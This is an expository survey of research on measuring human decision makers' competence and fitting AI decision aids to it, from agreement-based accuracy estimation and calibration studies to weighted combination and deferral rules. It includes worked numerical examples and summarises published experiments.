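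Differences between decision makers can help fill in the missing outcomes. If one manager rejects a certain type of applicant and another hires them, the firm can learn from the second manager's hires how the first manager's rejections would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a method on this idea, and Angelova and colleagues relied on something similar when they compared strict bail judges with lenient ones. The approach works best when cases reach decision makers more or less at random, and it can't recover outcomes for applicants whom every manager would reject.

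Decision makers may also act on information that nobody recorded. A manager who hires one of two applicants with identical files may have noticed something in the interview, so the successful applicant's performance is a poor guide to how the other would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range. Getting a single figure requires further assumptions, including that every kind of case has some chance of producing a visible outcome and that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether anyone sees the outcome is unrelated to what it would be. The second assumption is hard to defend for skilled interviewers, whose job includes noticing what the file leaves out.

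### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Where outcomes are missing, designers can look at how much people agree. The 2018 paper on expert consistency proposes treating a decision as correct when experts make it consistently, if there is reason to think the consistency comes from expertise. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this in simulations modelled partly on child maltreatment hotlines, where workers learn what happened only in the cases they decide to investigate. Some of the simulated experts' decisions shared a bias. Combining expert consistency with observed outcomes worked better than the alternatives, except in what the paper calls the method's failure mode.

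Agreement can also show who is accurate, even if nobody knows any of the right answers. Suppose three doctors read the same X-rays for signs of a disease. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, and they make their mistakes independently. The first doctor will agree with each of the others on 58% of cases, because both are right in 54% (0.9 × 0.6) and both are wrong in 4% (0.1 × 0.4). The other two will agree with each other on only 52%.

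A designer who knows only these three rates can work out the first doctor's accuracy. Let each doctor's edge be twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives an edge of 0 and perfection gives 1. Two doctors agree with probability (1 + the product of their edges) / 2. The product is therefore 0.16 for the first doctor and either colleague, and 0.04 for the two colleagues. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.04 gives the square of the first doctor's edge, 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

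The Dawid–Skene method (1979) extends this reasoning to any number of people and possible answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes its two alternating steps. One step uses the current estimates of everyone's reliability to calculate the probability of each possible answer for each case. The other uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each person gives each answer when a particular answer is true. The calculation can start from the majority's answers, and the steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

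Reliable people therefore count for more. If the first doctor reports disease, her two colleagues report none, and disease is as likely as not beforehand, the odds of disease are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, so the method's answer is disease even though the majority reported none.

The Dawid–Skene method can also detect when someone makes one kind of mistake more than another. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation in which annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, with three annotators for each item. Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, while majority voting and a rule that gave each annotator one overall weight both recovered 79.4%. The simulated group included two annotators who were wrong more often than right. In a version without them, the advantage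 shrank to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

An extension called GLAD also accounts for the difficulty of each case, so it works much like item response theory but doesn't need an answer key. It bases a person's chance of being right on their ability multiplied by how easy the case is. On the hardest cases everyone's chance is close to 50%, so disagreement there is weak evidence about anyone's ability.

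This method depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose the second and third doctors trained together and always give the same answer, which is still right only 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on every case and with the first doctor, who is the best of the three, on 58% of cases. The same arithmetic then estimates their accuracy at 100% and the first doctor's at 58%.

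The agreement rates could also be the same if everyone were usually wrong. In the original example, the three doctors would agree just as often if their accuracies were 10%, 40% and 40%, because two people agree whether they are both right or both make the same mistake. The calculation therefore has to assume that most people are better than chance, which can't be tested using the agreement rates alone.

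Competence is also hard to measure on questions where reasonable people differ. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to safety ratings and found that it treated legitimate disagreement by a minority as incompetence. The method assumes that each case has one right answer, so it attributes disagreement to error.

A set of cases with known answers protects against the first two failures. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how AI models understand video and sound, fixed the answers for a trusted subset of clips and started its estimates of each annotator's reliability from their errors on that subset. Its in-house experts had no track record, so they were given a favourable prior worth 50 answers. This is also shrinkage, but towards a belief about experts rather than a measured average. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics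 and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and started its estimates from 400 items that people had labelled. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to work out the accuracy of each.

There is also a much simpler method, which is to see how often each person agrees with everyone else. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, studied decisions with two possible answers. If a colleague is right with probability *p*, a person with accuracy *c* should agree with that colleague on a share of cases equal to:

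*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

Agreement with others is a sign of accuracy as long as people are, on average, right more than half the time. If a colleague is right 70% of the time, someone with 80% accuracy agrees with them on 62% of cases, and someone with 60% accuracy agrees on 54%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the more accurate person agrees with them on 44% of cases and the less accurate person on 48%.

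Kurvers and colleagues checked this on four sets of decisions where they knew the answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking people by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer on images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
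| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to pick out the stronger and weaker people. This is far fewer than the 323 cases in the earlier calculation because choosing people from the upper part of a group doesn't require an accurate figure for any of them. But a designer can't tell from a ranking whether the best person is better than the aid, and the simple rule depends on that comparison.

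People whose decisions resembled their colleagues' were more accurate only on cases that most people got right. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) found a similar weakness in confidence, as people are more confident in judgements that others widely share, whether or not those judgements are correct. Kurvers and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when errors are more alike within some subgroups than others. For example, two doctors from a school with better methods could look like the worst in a hospital where everyone else learned the same outdated ones. The researchers saw no sign of this problem in their data.

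Judging people's competence by how closely they resemble their colleagues is a serious weakness in a fitted aid, because the people who most deserve to overrule the aid may be the ones who see what their colleagues miss. Only a tenth of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. If most judges override it for the same bad reasons, ranking judges by how much their overrides resemble other judges' could put the best ones last.

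### Separating skill from caution

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how a person trades one kind of error against another. For example, three radiologists might each see 100 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Correctly diagnosed | False alarms | Missed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Second | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 86% |
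| Third | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 80% |

The second radiologist looks less competent than the first but may only be more cautious. He catches two more cases of pneumonia but raises eight more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary treatment. In the standard model of how people detect a signal in noise, the two have the same skill, with an AUC of about 0.92. The third radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in as many patients as the second but has an AUC of only 0.75. A difference in caution alone could not explain why she both raises more false alarms and misses more cases than the first.

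Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists' diagnoses of pneumonia. They note that the standard approach attributes differences between decision makers entirely to their preferences, such as how much they fear missing a case. Their model also lets skill vary. Diagnosis rates varied widely between radiologists, and the evidence suggested that skill accounted for much of the variation.

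The approach needs patients to be assigned to radiologists almost at random. Otherwise, a radiologist may have a high diagnosis rate because their patients are sicker. A hospital where senior radiologists choose their own cases would therefore learn less from this approach. Even with near-random assignment, Chan and colleagues describe skill and preferences as partially identified, meaning the data may fit a range of combinations of the two.

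Separating the two kinds of error also requires more data. Each radiologist in the breast cancer study above read 155 mammograms, but only 27 were from patients with cancer. If a radiologist caught 70% of those cancers, the margin of error on that rate would be about 17 percentage points. A designer who ignores the distinction will need fewer cases but may send extra advice to a radiologist who differs from the designer only in worrying more about missed cancers.

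### Once the advice is on the screen

An aid that is in use spoils the record it depends on, because it changes the decisions that go into it. Suppose Bob adopts the aid's answer on a random half of type A cases and uses his own judgement on the rest. His record will show an accuracy of 70%, halfway between his own 65% and the aid's 75%. If the designer knows that Bob follows the aid with probability *q*, there is a way back:

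competence = (recorded accuracy − *q* × the aid's accuracy) / (1 − *q*)

The division also magnifies the sampling error. At a *q* of one half, the margin of error doubles, so getting it down to 5 points takes about 1,300 cases instead of 323. At a *q* of 90%, the same margin takes about a hundred times as many cases as an unaided record would. People don't follow advice at random, either. If Bob follows it mostly when he is unsure, the formula will overstate his competence.

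The designer could ask Bob for his own answer before showing the aid's. This takes extra time on every case, and someone who knows that help is coming may not think very hard about a first answer. A cleaner remedy is to withhold advice occasionally, on cases chosen at random. If the aid withheld advice only on cases that were difficult for it, people would be tested on an unusual set of cases. Bob also has to know that the choice is random. Otherwise he may infer something from the missing advice, as McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring managers can when they get no recommendation.

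Withholding advice leads to more mistakes. If Bob decides 1,000 type A cases a year and the aid withholds its advice on 100 of them, he will make about 10 more mistakes than if he always followed it. After a year, the estimate of his competence will still have a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about three and a half years and lead to about 35 extra mistakes in total. By then, his skill may have changed through practice or lack of it.

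The harm falls on the patients or defendants in those cases, who gain nothing from the measurement. Testing people on old cases with known answers avoids this harm. But people may behave differently on a test, and old cases have known answers only where someone could find out what happened, so the selective labels problem can return.

Withholding the aid's advice also no longer guarantees that a person decides alone, because they can ask a chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that doesn't know whether the person will also consult a personal AI. The adviser can predict what that AI will recommend and chooses its own recommendation to bring the person's final estimate as close as possible to a target. The person averages the recommendations with their own prior view, giving more weight to whatever they trust more.

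Suppose the right answer is 100, the person initially believes 100, and their personal AI recommends 120. The person gives equal weight to their own belief, the adviser's recommendation and, when they consult it, the AI's recommendation. If they consult the AI 60% of the time, the adviser's best recommendation is 92, which partly offsets the AI's error. The person then estimates 104 with the AI and 96 without it, so the estimate is wrong either way. With these weights, 60% is the worst rate for the adviser. If the person always consulted the AI, the adviser could cancel the error by recommending 80, and if the person never did, the adviser could recommend 100.

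The model is purely theoretical and assumes the adviser knows a lot, including how often the person consults the AI and how much they trust it. Liu and Sinchaisri also study what to recommend rather than how to measure competence. But their result suggests that occasional, unseen use of another AI is harder to handle than constant use, and the same is probably true when measuring competence.

Suppose Bob consults a personal AI with 85% accuracy for 60% of the type A cases on which the aid gives no advice, and copies its answers. He will score 77% and appear better than the aid. This may be the right number for deciding whether to show him advice, since it reflects what he does without the aid. It is the wrong number if the hospital wants to know how he would manage during an outage, or if his vote is supposed to be an independent check on an AI. If several of Bob's colleagues use the same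 chatbot, any method based on agreement will also count their shared errors as evidence of competence, as happened with the two doctors who trained together.

People may also try to game the estimate once they know what depends on it. They have a reason to look more competent than they are if they want to stay free to overrule the aid, and less competent if they want more help or less responsibility. In the worked example, Bob could reach the aid's accuracy on type A by copying the 85% accurate chatbot on half of his test cases. This would harm nobody on those cases, since his answers would improve. Alice would have to deliberately replace one in six of her correct answers with wrong ones before the aid started advising her on type A. She is unlikely to do that to real patients, but she would lose nothing by doing it on archived cases.

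Item response theory offers some protection against people who fail on purpose, because they may not know which cases others find hard. A radiologist who misses several easy fractures but catches most of the subtle ones doesn't fit the model. Tiredness or unusual training can produce the same pattern, so it is a reason to test her again rather than evidence that she cheated. Copying from a chatbot is harder to spot if the chatbot makes most of its errors on the cases people find hard, because the copied answers then look like those of a more skilled person.

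## Estimating who is more likely to be right on a single case

A competence score is an average over many cases, but an aid has to handle each case individually. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) gave people an algorithm and told them, correctly, that it was right 70% of the time. In tasks such as judging which way a field of dots was moving, the typical participant was right on about 95% of the easier cases and 52% of the harder ones. Like Alice in the worked example, this person should overrule the algorithm on some cases and follow it on others, which an overall score can't show.

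A competence profile captures this difference only if someone has already sorted the cases into easy and hard. Real cases differ in many ways, and a person may have decided only one or two that closely resemble the next. Many aids therefore use only the machine's confidence. For example, they might urge the user to be sceptical whenever it falls below 70%. But if the machine has a 60% chance of being right and the user has a 50% chance, scepticism makes the decision worse. *Who Should I Trust* describes an early attempt to estimate how likely the person is to be right on each case and compare this with the machine's confidence.

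### From 20 decisions to an estimate

The researchers chose a task that needs no expertise, guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw the person's age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The data covered 48,842 people with known incomes. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose confidence usually matches its accuracy well.

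The method has four steps. First, the participant decides 20 cases without help. Second, a program fits a decision tree to those decisions. The tree is a series of questions, such as whether someone is over 40, that leads to a prediction of what the participant would decide, whether or not that decision is right. Third, the program turns the tree into if-then rules, and the participant corrects any that don't match how they think. (In a trial with 20 people, seven of the ten who had to edit the tree itself said it represented their reasoning badly. One of them sometimes looked at age first and sometimes at education.) Fourth, the program finds the 10 past cases most similar to the new one, uses the rules to predict how the participant would have decided each, and checks these predictions against the known answers. The participant never has to see those 10 cases, so the method needs few real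 decisions.

Past cases that are less similar to the new one count for less:

estimate = average over the 10 cases of [*w* × *r* + (1 − *w*) × 50%], where *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*)

Here *r* is 1 if the participant would probably have got the past case right and 0 if not. The distance between the past case and the new one, *d*, is calculated from their attributes. An identical case has a weight of 1, while a very distant case has a weight close to 0 and contributes an estimate of about 50%, the same as a guess.

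Suppose the rules predict that a participant would get 8 of the 10 past cases right. If all 10 are at a distance of 2, *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. If the distance is 0.5, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate is 74%. An AI that is 70% confident is therefore more likely than the participant to be right when the distance is 2, but less likely when it is 0.5.

The formula shrinks the estimate towards 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, rather than towards the average person's accuracy, which was about 70% in a pilot study. This understates people's competence on unusual cases. At a distance of 2, even someone who got 10 out of 10 right can't get an estimate above 75%, and the AI's confidence is not reduced to match. The problem was probably small in this task, because the program could choose from about 34,000 past cases that differed in only five attributes. It would be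 worse in a hospital with a few hundred old cases.

Errors in the rules also distort the estimate. In a test with 30 people, the edited rules correctly predicted 80.7% of their decisions on 20 new cases. The unedited rules predicted 77.5%, which was not significantly worse, so the editing may not be worth people's time. If the rules mispredict a fifth of someone's decisions at random, a person who would get 90% of the similar cases right will appear to get only 74% right. The aid could then recommend its own answer to someone who is much more likely to be right than it is.

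The researchers checked the estimates in two ways, using the same 30 people. For one check, they averaged each person's estimates over the 20 new cases and found that these averages had a correlation of 0.48 with people's actual accuracy. The method can therefore tell stronger people from weaker ones to some extent. The correlation isn't evidence that the method works on single cases, because giving each person one fixed score for all 20 cases could produce the same result.

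The other check is more relevant because it used only the cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both, so it mattered whose answer was used. The method picked the right party in 76.4% of these cases, compared with 66.7% for a simple rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%. The difference was statistically significant.

### Three ways to use the estimate

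In the main experiment, which produced 289 valid responses, participants decided 20 cases alone, edited their rules and then decided 20 more. For the second 20, the researchers divided them into five groups. One group had no help, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. The other three had aids that also used the estimate of the participant's own chance of being right:

- **Estimates shown.** The aid displayed the participant's estimate and the AI's on two gauges, said which of them was more likely to be right, and gave the AI's recommendation.
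- **Order changed.** If the participant's estimate was higher, they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change their mind. If the AI's was higher, they saw the recommendation immediately.
- **Advice sometimes hidden.** The aid always showed an explanation of the AI's prediction, but it showed the recommendation only when the AI's estimate was higher.

| Group | Accuracy | *p*-value against AI confidence alone |
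|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | |
| AI confidence alone | 72.0% | |
| Estimates shown | 75.8% | 0.078 |
| Order changed | 76.7% | 0.027 |
| Advice sometimes hidden | 75.4% | 0.078 |

All three groups with fitted aids scored higher than people with no help and higher than the AI, which was right 70% of the time. But only changing the order was significantly better than AI confidence alone at the 5% level.

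The gains came mainly from cases where the AI was wrong. People with fitted aids accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations than people who saw only its confidence, although the difference fell just short of significance for those who saw both estimates. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference in how often people agreed with it. But when the participant's estimate was higher than the AI's and the AI was right, people whose aid hid its recommendation did worse than the other two groups with fitted aids.

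It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the estimates themselves. People tend to rely less on advice when asked to decide before seeing it, whatever the reason for asking. The experiment had no group that decided first on randomly chosen cases, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of choosing the right cases. Showing people both estimates was the cleanest test of whether the estimates helped, and its advantage wasn't significant.

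People and the AI were often right on the same cases, which also limited the possible gain. Out of 100 cases, the AI was right on 70. People with no help were right on about 56 of those and about 16 of the other 30. Only one of them was right in about 30 cases, so an aid that always chose correctly would have scored about 86%. If the method had picked the right party in 76.4% of those cases, as it did in the earlier test, and people had always followed it, they would have scored about 79%. The simple confidence rule would have scored about 76%. The real groups all scored lower than these estimates, but the fitted aids' advantage of 3 to 5 points is roughly what one would expect from the earlier test.

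People did not always do what the estimates implied. Among those who saw both estimates, 23% doubted that the system could judge their ability, 25% said they ignored the numbers, 32% said they followed whichever estimate was higher, and 10% looked at the estimates only when they were unsure. One participant objected that the AI didn't know them. Of the people whose aid changed the order, 46% said it made little difference because they treated the AI as a second opinion anyway.

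These results come from lay people guessing incomes with very little at stake. The researchers also selected the cases so that the AI would be right on exactly 70%, close to what people managed alone. The earlier calculation of *G* and *L* showed that information about the person is worth most when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, so it would help less with a much better AI. The method also may not transfer to expert work. It describes each person with a few if-then rules, which are enough for a guess based on five attributes but not for how a radiologist reads an image. Professionals also learn on the job, but the researchers did not update anyone's rules during the last 20 cases.

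### Asking people how sure they are

Asking people how sure they are on each case would be much easier, and their answers could reflect private information that the aid lacks. But *Who Should I Trust* mentions a small preliminary study in which participants' confidence had no significant relationship with their accuracy.

To be useful here, confidence has to be higher on the cases a person gets right than on those they get wrong. This is different from calibration, which researchers often measure as:

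calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of cases × |accuracy − stated confidence|)

Suppose someone says they are 95% sure on half of their cases and gets 80% of those right. On the other half, they say they are 80% sure and get 60% right. Their calibration error averages 17.5 percentage points. If an aid compared their stated confidence directly with that of an AI that is 70% confident on every case and right 70% of the time, it would always use the person's answer and score 70% overall. An aid with access to the person's record could instead treat "95% sure" as 80% and "80% sure" as 60%. It would then use the AI's answer on the less certain half and score 75%.

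Suppose a person reports 70% confidence in every decision and is right 70% of the time. Their calibration error is zero, but an aid can't use their confidence to tell which decisions are more likely to be right. An aid can correct for overconfidence if it has enough past decisions, but it can't make confidence informative if it doesn't differ between right and wrong decisions. The same is true of the AI's confidence, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes as a guide to better decisions when it reliably tracks whether the AI is right.

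Liang and colleagues found that people can sometimes judge for themselves whether they or an algorithm is more likely to be right. Their participants knew the algorithm's accuracy and had feedback on their own, and they mostly ignored its advice on easier cases and used it on harder ones. For a task like this, an aid might only need to show people their score and its own, without estimating anything about a single case. But the difference between 95% and 52% accuracy is very large, and people probably noticed which cases were hard, which is less obvious when they are guessing incomes.

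People's judgements of their overall performance can be badly wrong. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. They gave 249 people logical reasoning questions and an AI that was right on four out of every six. After each batch of six, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly with the AI's help. In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. The overestimators were right 45% of the time, compared with 61% for accurate estimators and 72% for underestimators. When they disagreed with the AI, the overestimators adopted its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for accurate estimators.

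He and colleagues conclude that overestimating yourself leads to underreliance. However, the way they sorted people would produce some of this pattern even if overestimating had no effect. If everyone estimated four out of six, those who got three right would count as overestimators and those who got five right as underestimators, even if they differed only in luck. Rejecting a mostly correct AI also lowers a person's score, which makes them more likely to count as an overestimator.

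The same problem affects He and colleagues' attempt to correct people's self-assessments. Between the two batches, about half of the participants took a tutorial with four questions, the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. Afterwards, people who had misjudged their score misjudged it by less. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, though the rise was not significant. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators overconfident, or less willing to rely on the AI after seeing its mistakes. But regression to the mean would move both groups in these directions even without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy in the second batch.

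This study concerned whole batches and scores achieved with help, so it doesn't show whether people know which individual answers to doubt. An aid that uses people's confidence as evidence of their competence should ask for it before giving advice. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. After help from an AI, their average confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8, and it rose whether or not the AI agreed with the reference labels. When the AI disagreed completely with those labels, people's accuracy, measured as their own agreement with the labels, fell from 26% to 18%.

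Even confidence that reveals little about competence can predict whether someone will accept advice. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and 35.9% at the highest. The relationship held after the researchers allowed for whether the person and the AI were right. An aid has to predict whether someone will take its advice, and it could therefore use confidence ratings for this without treating them as a measure of competence.

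### Calibrating and shaping confidence

It may be possible to make unreliable confidence more reliable. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to do this so that people could compare themselves with the AI on each case. They point out that some users in *Who Should I Trust* had doubted the system's estimates, and that steering people by changing what they see may compromise their autonomy.

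They first tested three methods on the income task, with 241 people and no AI:

- One group had to say what might make their answer wrong before they rated their confidence.
- Another group could bet up to 10 coins on each answer.
- A third group practised on 20 extra cases, and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been too confident.

Considering the opposite answer and practising with feedback both reduced calibration error, but betting did not. People who considered the opposite answer found the task more demanding. People who received no intervention had the worst calibration, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs. This is another reason not to let people decide how much weight an aid should give their confidence.

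Ma and colleagues then had 117 people work with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half had practised with feedback first. When those who had practised disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to go with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They also showed less underreliance, but no less overreliance, and they were not significantly more accurate in disagreements.

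Their final decisions were more accurate overall, but much of this improvement probably came from practice at the task. They were already right 78% of the time before they saw any advice, and the advice did not significantly improve on that. A fairer comparison would have given the other group 20 practice cases with the right answers but no feedback on their confidence.

Better calibration also did harm when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. In these cases, the people who had practised made more errors than those who hadn't, because following the more confident party is sensible on average but fails here. In *Who Should I Trust*, showing both estimates and changing the order each helped in such cases, compared with showing only the AI's confidence. The two experiments had different comparison groups, so this is weak evidence that a separate estimate of the person's competence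 offers protection that calibrated confidence does not.

A more controversial idea is to deliberately raise or lower people's confidence, which Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) call self-confidence shaping in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants made an initial prediction, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final one, for a total of 2,420 decisions.

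| When the person disagreed with the AI | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

Takayanagi and colleagues report that shaping people's confidence could improve the performance of people and AI together by nearly 50%. This figure compares acceptance rates, not accuracy. When the AI was right, people with low confidence accepted its answer 13.3 percentage points more often than people with high confidence, a relative increase of about 48%. The researchers never changed anyone's confidence. They compared decisions that people already felt more or less sure about, and their estimate assumes confidence can be controlled perfectly.

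To get the full benefit, an aid would have to lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong. But if the aid could detect when the AI is wrong, it could correct the answer instead of changing people's confidence. Without that ability, lowering confidence makes people accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad. Based on the rates in the table, and assuming that confidence causes the difference between them, lowering confidence would improve decisions only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

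An aid could use an estimate of who is more likely to be right to choose which way to steer a person, but errors in the estimate would lead it to steer some people in the wrong direction. Takayanagi and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a person's confidence in each case will be high or low, not whether the person will be right. Using information about the person and the text, the model was correct about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

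They also wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative version of each summary without changing the facts. People were more confident after reading the positive and negative versions than the neutral one, so the researchers suggest that rewording a text could shape confidence. Changing confidence this way would not make anyone more competent, and it would make confidence less useful as evidence, because the aid could not separate the effect of its own wording from the person's judgement.

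Keeping the AI's confidence consistent with the person's may have a benefit of its own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, perfect alignment between the two makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently. This theoretical result assumes far closer alignment than people showed in these experiments.

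## Weighing and routing judgements by competence

In the methods described so far, the person makes the final decision, and people often don't do what the estimates imply. A system can avoid this by combining the person's and the AI's answers itself, or by choosing which of them decides. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, twenty people solved visual puzzles while seeing the probability an AI gave to each option, and they were right 60.5% of the time. The researchers then applied a simple rule to the same data, using the AI's answer when it gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have been right 69.5% of the time.

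The rule did better than the people because it accepted 95% of the AI's correct answers, while they accepted 75.8%, though it corrected slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes. The researchers worked this out afterwards and did not test the rule on new people, so the 9-point gain is only a rough estimate.

### Weighing two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, which are equally likely before anyone looks at the case. A person with accuracy *p* answers yes. They would do this with probability *p* if yes is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong, so their answer multiplies the odds of yes by *p* / (1 − *p*). A machine that makes its errors independently multiplies the odds again in the same way, or divides them if its answer is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each answer a weight:

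weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The system adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. A person's weight is 0 if they guess at random, 0.85 if they are right 70% of the time, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. Below 50% the weight is negative, because an answer from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer.

If a person is right 70% of the time and a machine 80% of the time, the odds that they are right when they agree are 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 4 ÷ (7/3), or about 1.7 to 1, in the machine's favour.

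| | Share of cases | Chance that the system's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine agree | 62% | 90% |
| Person and machine disagree | 38% | 63% |

Overall, the system is right 80% of the time, the same as the machine alone, because the person's weight is always smaller and their vote never changes the answer. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) note in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* that a weighted vote between two parties can never be more accurate than the better of them.

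The person's answers still help identify which cases to doubt. Suppose a hospital has a specialist who is right 90% of the time, independently of the person and the machine, but can review only 38 of every 100 cases. Having her review a random 38 raises the hospital's accuracy from 80% to about 84%, while having her review the 38 on which the person and the machine disagree raises it to about 90%.

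The person can improve accuracy directly only if the person's or the machine's competence varies from case to case in a way the system can detect. If the machine is right 95% of the time on half the cases and 65% on the other half, its average is still 80%. But the person, who is right 70% of the time, now outweighs it on the second half, so the combination is right 82.5% of the time. The same thing happens when the person's competence varies, as Alice's does in the worked example.

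When there are two possible answers, weighing judgements by competence leads to the same decision as choosing whoever is more likely to be right. Weighing also gives a probability that the decision is correct, which helps in deciding whether to get another opinion.

### Using a person's typical mistakes

With three or more possible answers, it also matters which mistakes a person makes. A confusion matrix records this. It is a table of how often the person gives each answer when each answer is true. Kerrigan and colleagues combine it with the machine's probabilities using Bayes' rule. If the person's answer is *i*, the probability that the truth is *j* is:

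φ(*i*, *j*) × *m*(*j*) / sum over all answers *k* of [φ(*i*, *k*) × *m*(*k*)]

Here φ(*i*, *j*) is how often the person answers *i* when the truth is *j*, and *m*(*j*) is the machine's probability for *j*. Because neural networks tend to be overconfident, the method first calibrates the machine's probabilities.

Suppose a machine gives a skin lesion a 45% chance of being an ordinary mole, 40% a keratosis (a harmless growth) and 15% a melanoma. A doctor diagnoses melanoma. According to her record, she gives this diagnosis for 80% of melanomas, 5% of moles and 40% of keratoses.

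| | Machine's probability | Doctor diagnoses melanoma | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 45% | 5% | 0.0225 | 7% |
| Keratosis | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 53% |
| Melanoma | 15% | 80% | 0.12 | 40% |

The most likely answer is keratosis, which neither the doctor nor the machine chose. Choosing between their two answers could never have produced it. (Nobody should skip a biopsy when the chance of melanoma is 40%, so the probabilities matter more here than the top answer.)

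Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images that people had sorted into categories.

| Error rate | Person | Machine | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 10 categories | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| Images with added noise, 16 categories | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The combination made about a third fewer errors than the person, even though the machine was the weaker of the two. This was possible because the machine's confidence varied from image to image, and because the errors of people and machines were only weakly related. Jain and colleagues cite *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) as showing more generally that a combination can beat both parties when their errors are not closely correlated.

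Kerrigan and colleagues report that as few as ten images with known answers are enough to set up the method. Ten images can't fill in a table with 100 or 256 cells, so the method starts by assuming that people usually give the right answer and adjusts that assumption as data comes in. This is another use of shrinkage, and with so few images the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. Another version, which extends the Dawid–Skene method, needs no known answers.

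The experiment also provides little information about individuals. For each image, the researchers picked one answer at random from those that different online workers had given, so the "person" in the table is an average worker. A hospital could build a matrix for each doctor, but it would need many more cases to identify one doctor's typical mistakes reliably.

### Choosing who decides

Combining answers requires the person to judge every case. Routing saves this work, because the person sees only the cases the system sends them. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, set out the usual objective, which is to minimise the average over all cases of:

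(1 − *r*) × machine's error + *r* × person's error

If all errors count equally, the best rule is to send a case to the person when their chance of getting it right is at least as high as the machine's probability for its top answer, and otherwise to let the machine decide. *Who Should I Trust* made almost the same comparison, but left the participant free to ignore it.

The hard part is estimating the person's chance of being right. Early routing systems learned to do this from one expert's past decisions while learning to do the task itself. If one doctor replaced another, the system would keep sending the new doctor the cases that suited the previous one. Later versions handled several experts but had a separate output for each, so hiring a new doctor still meant retraining the system.

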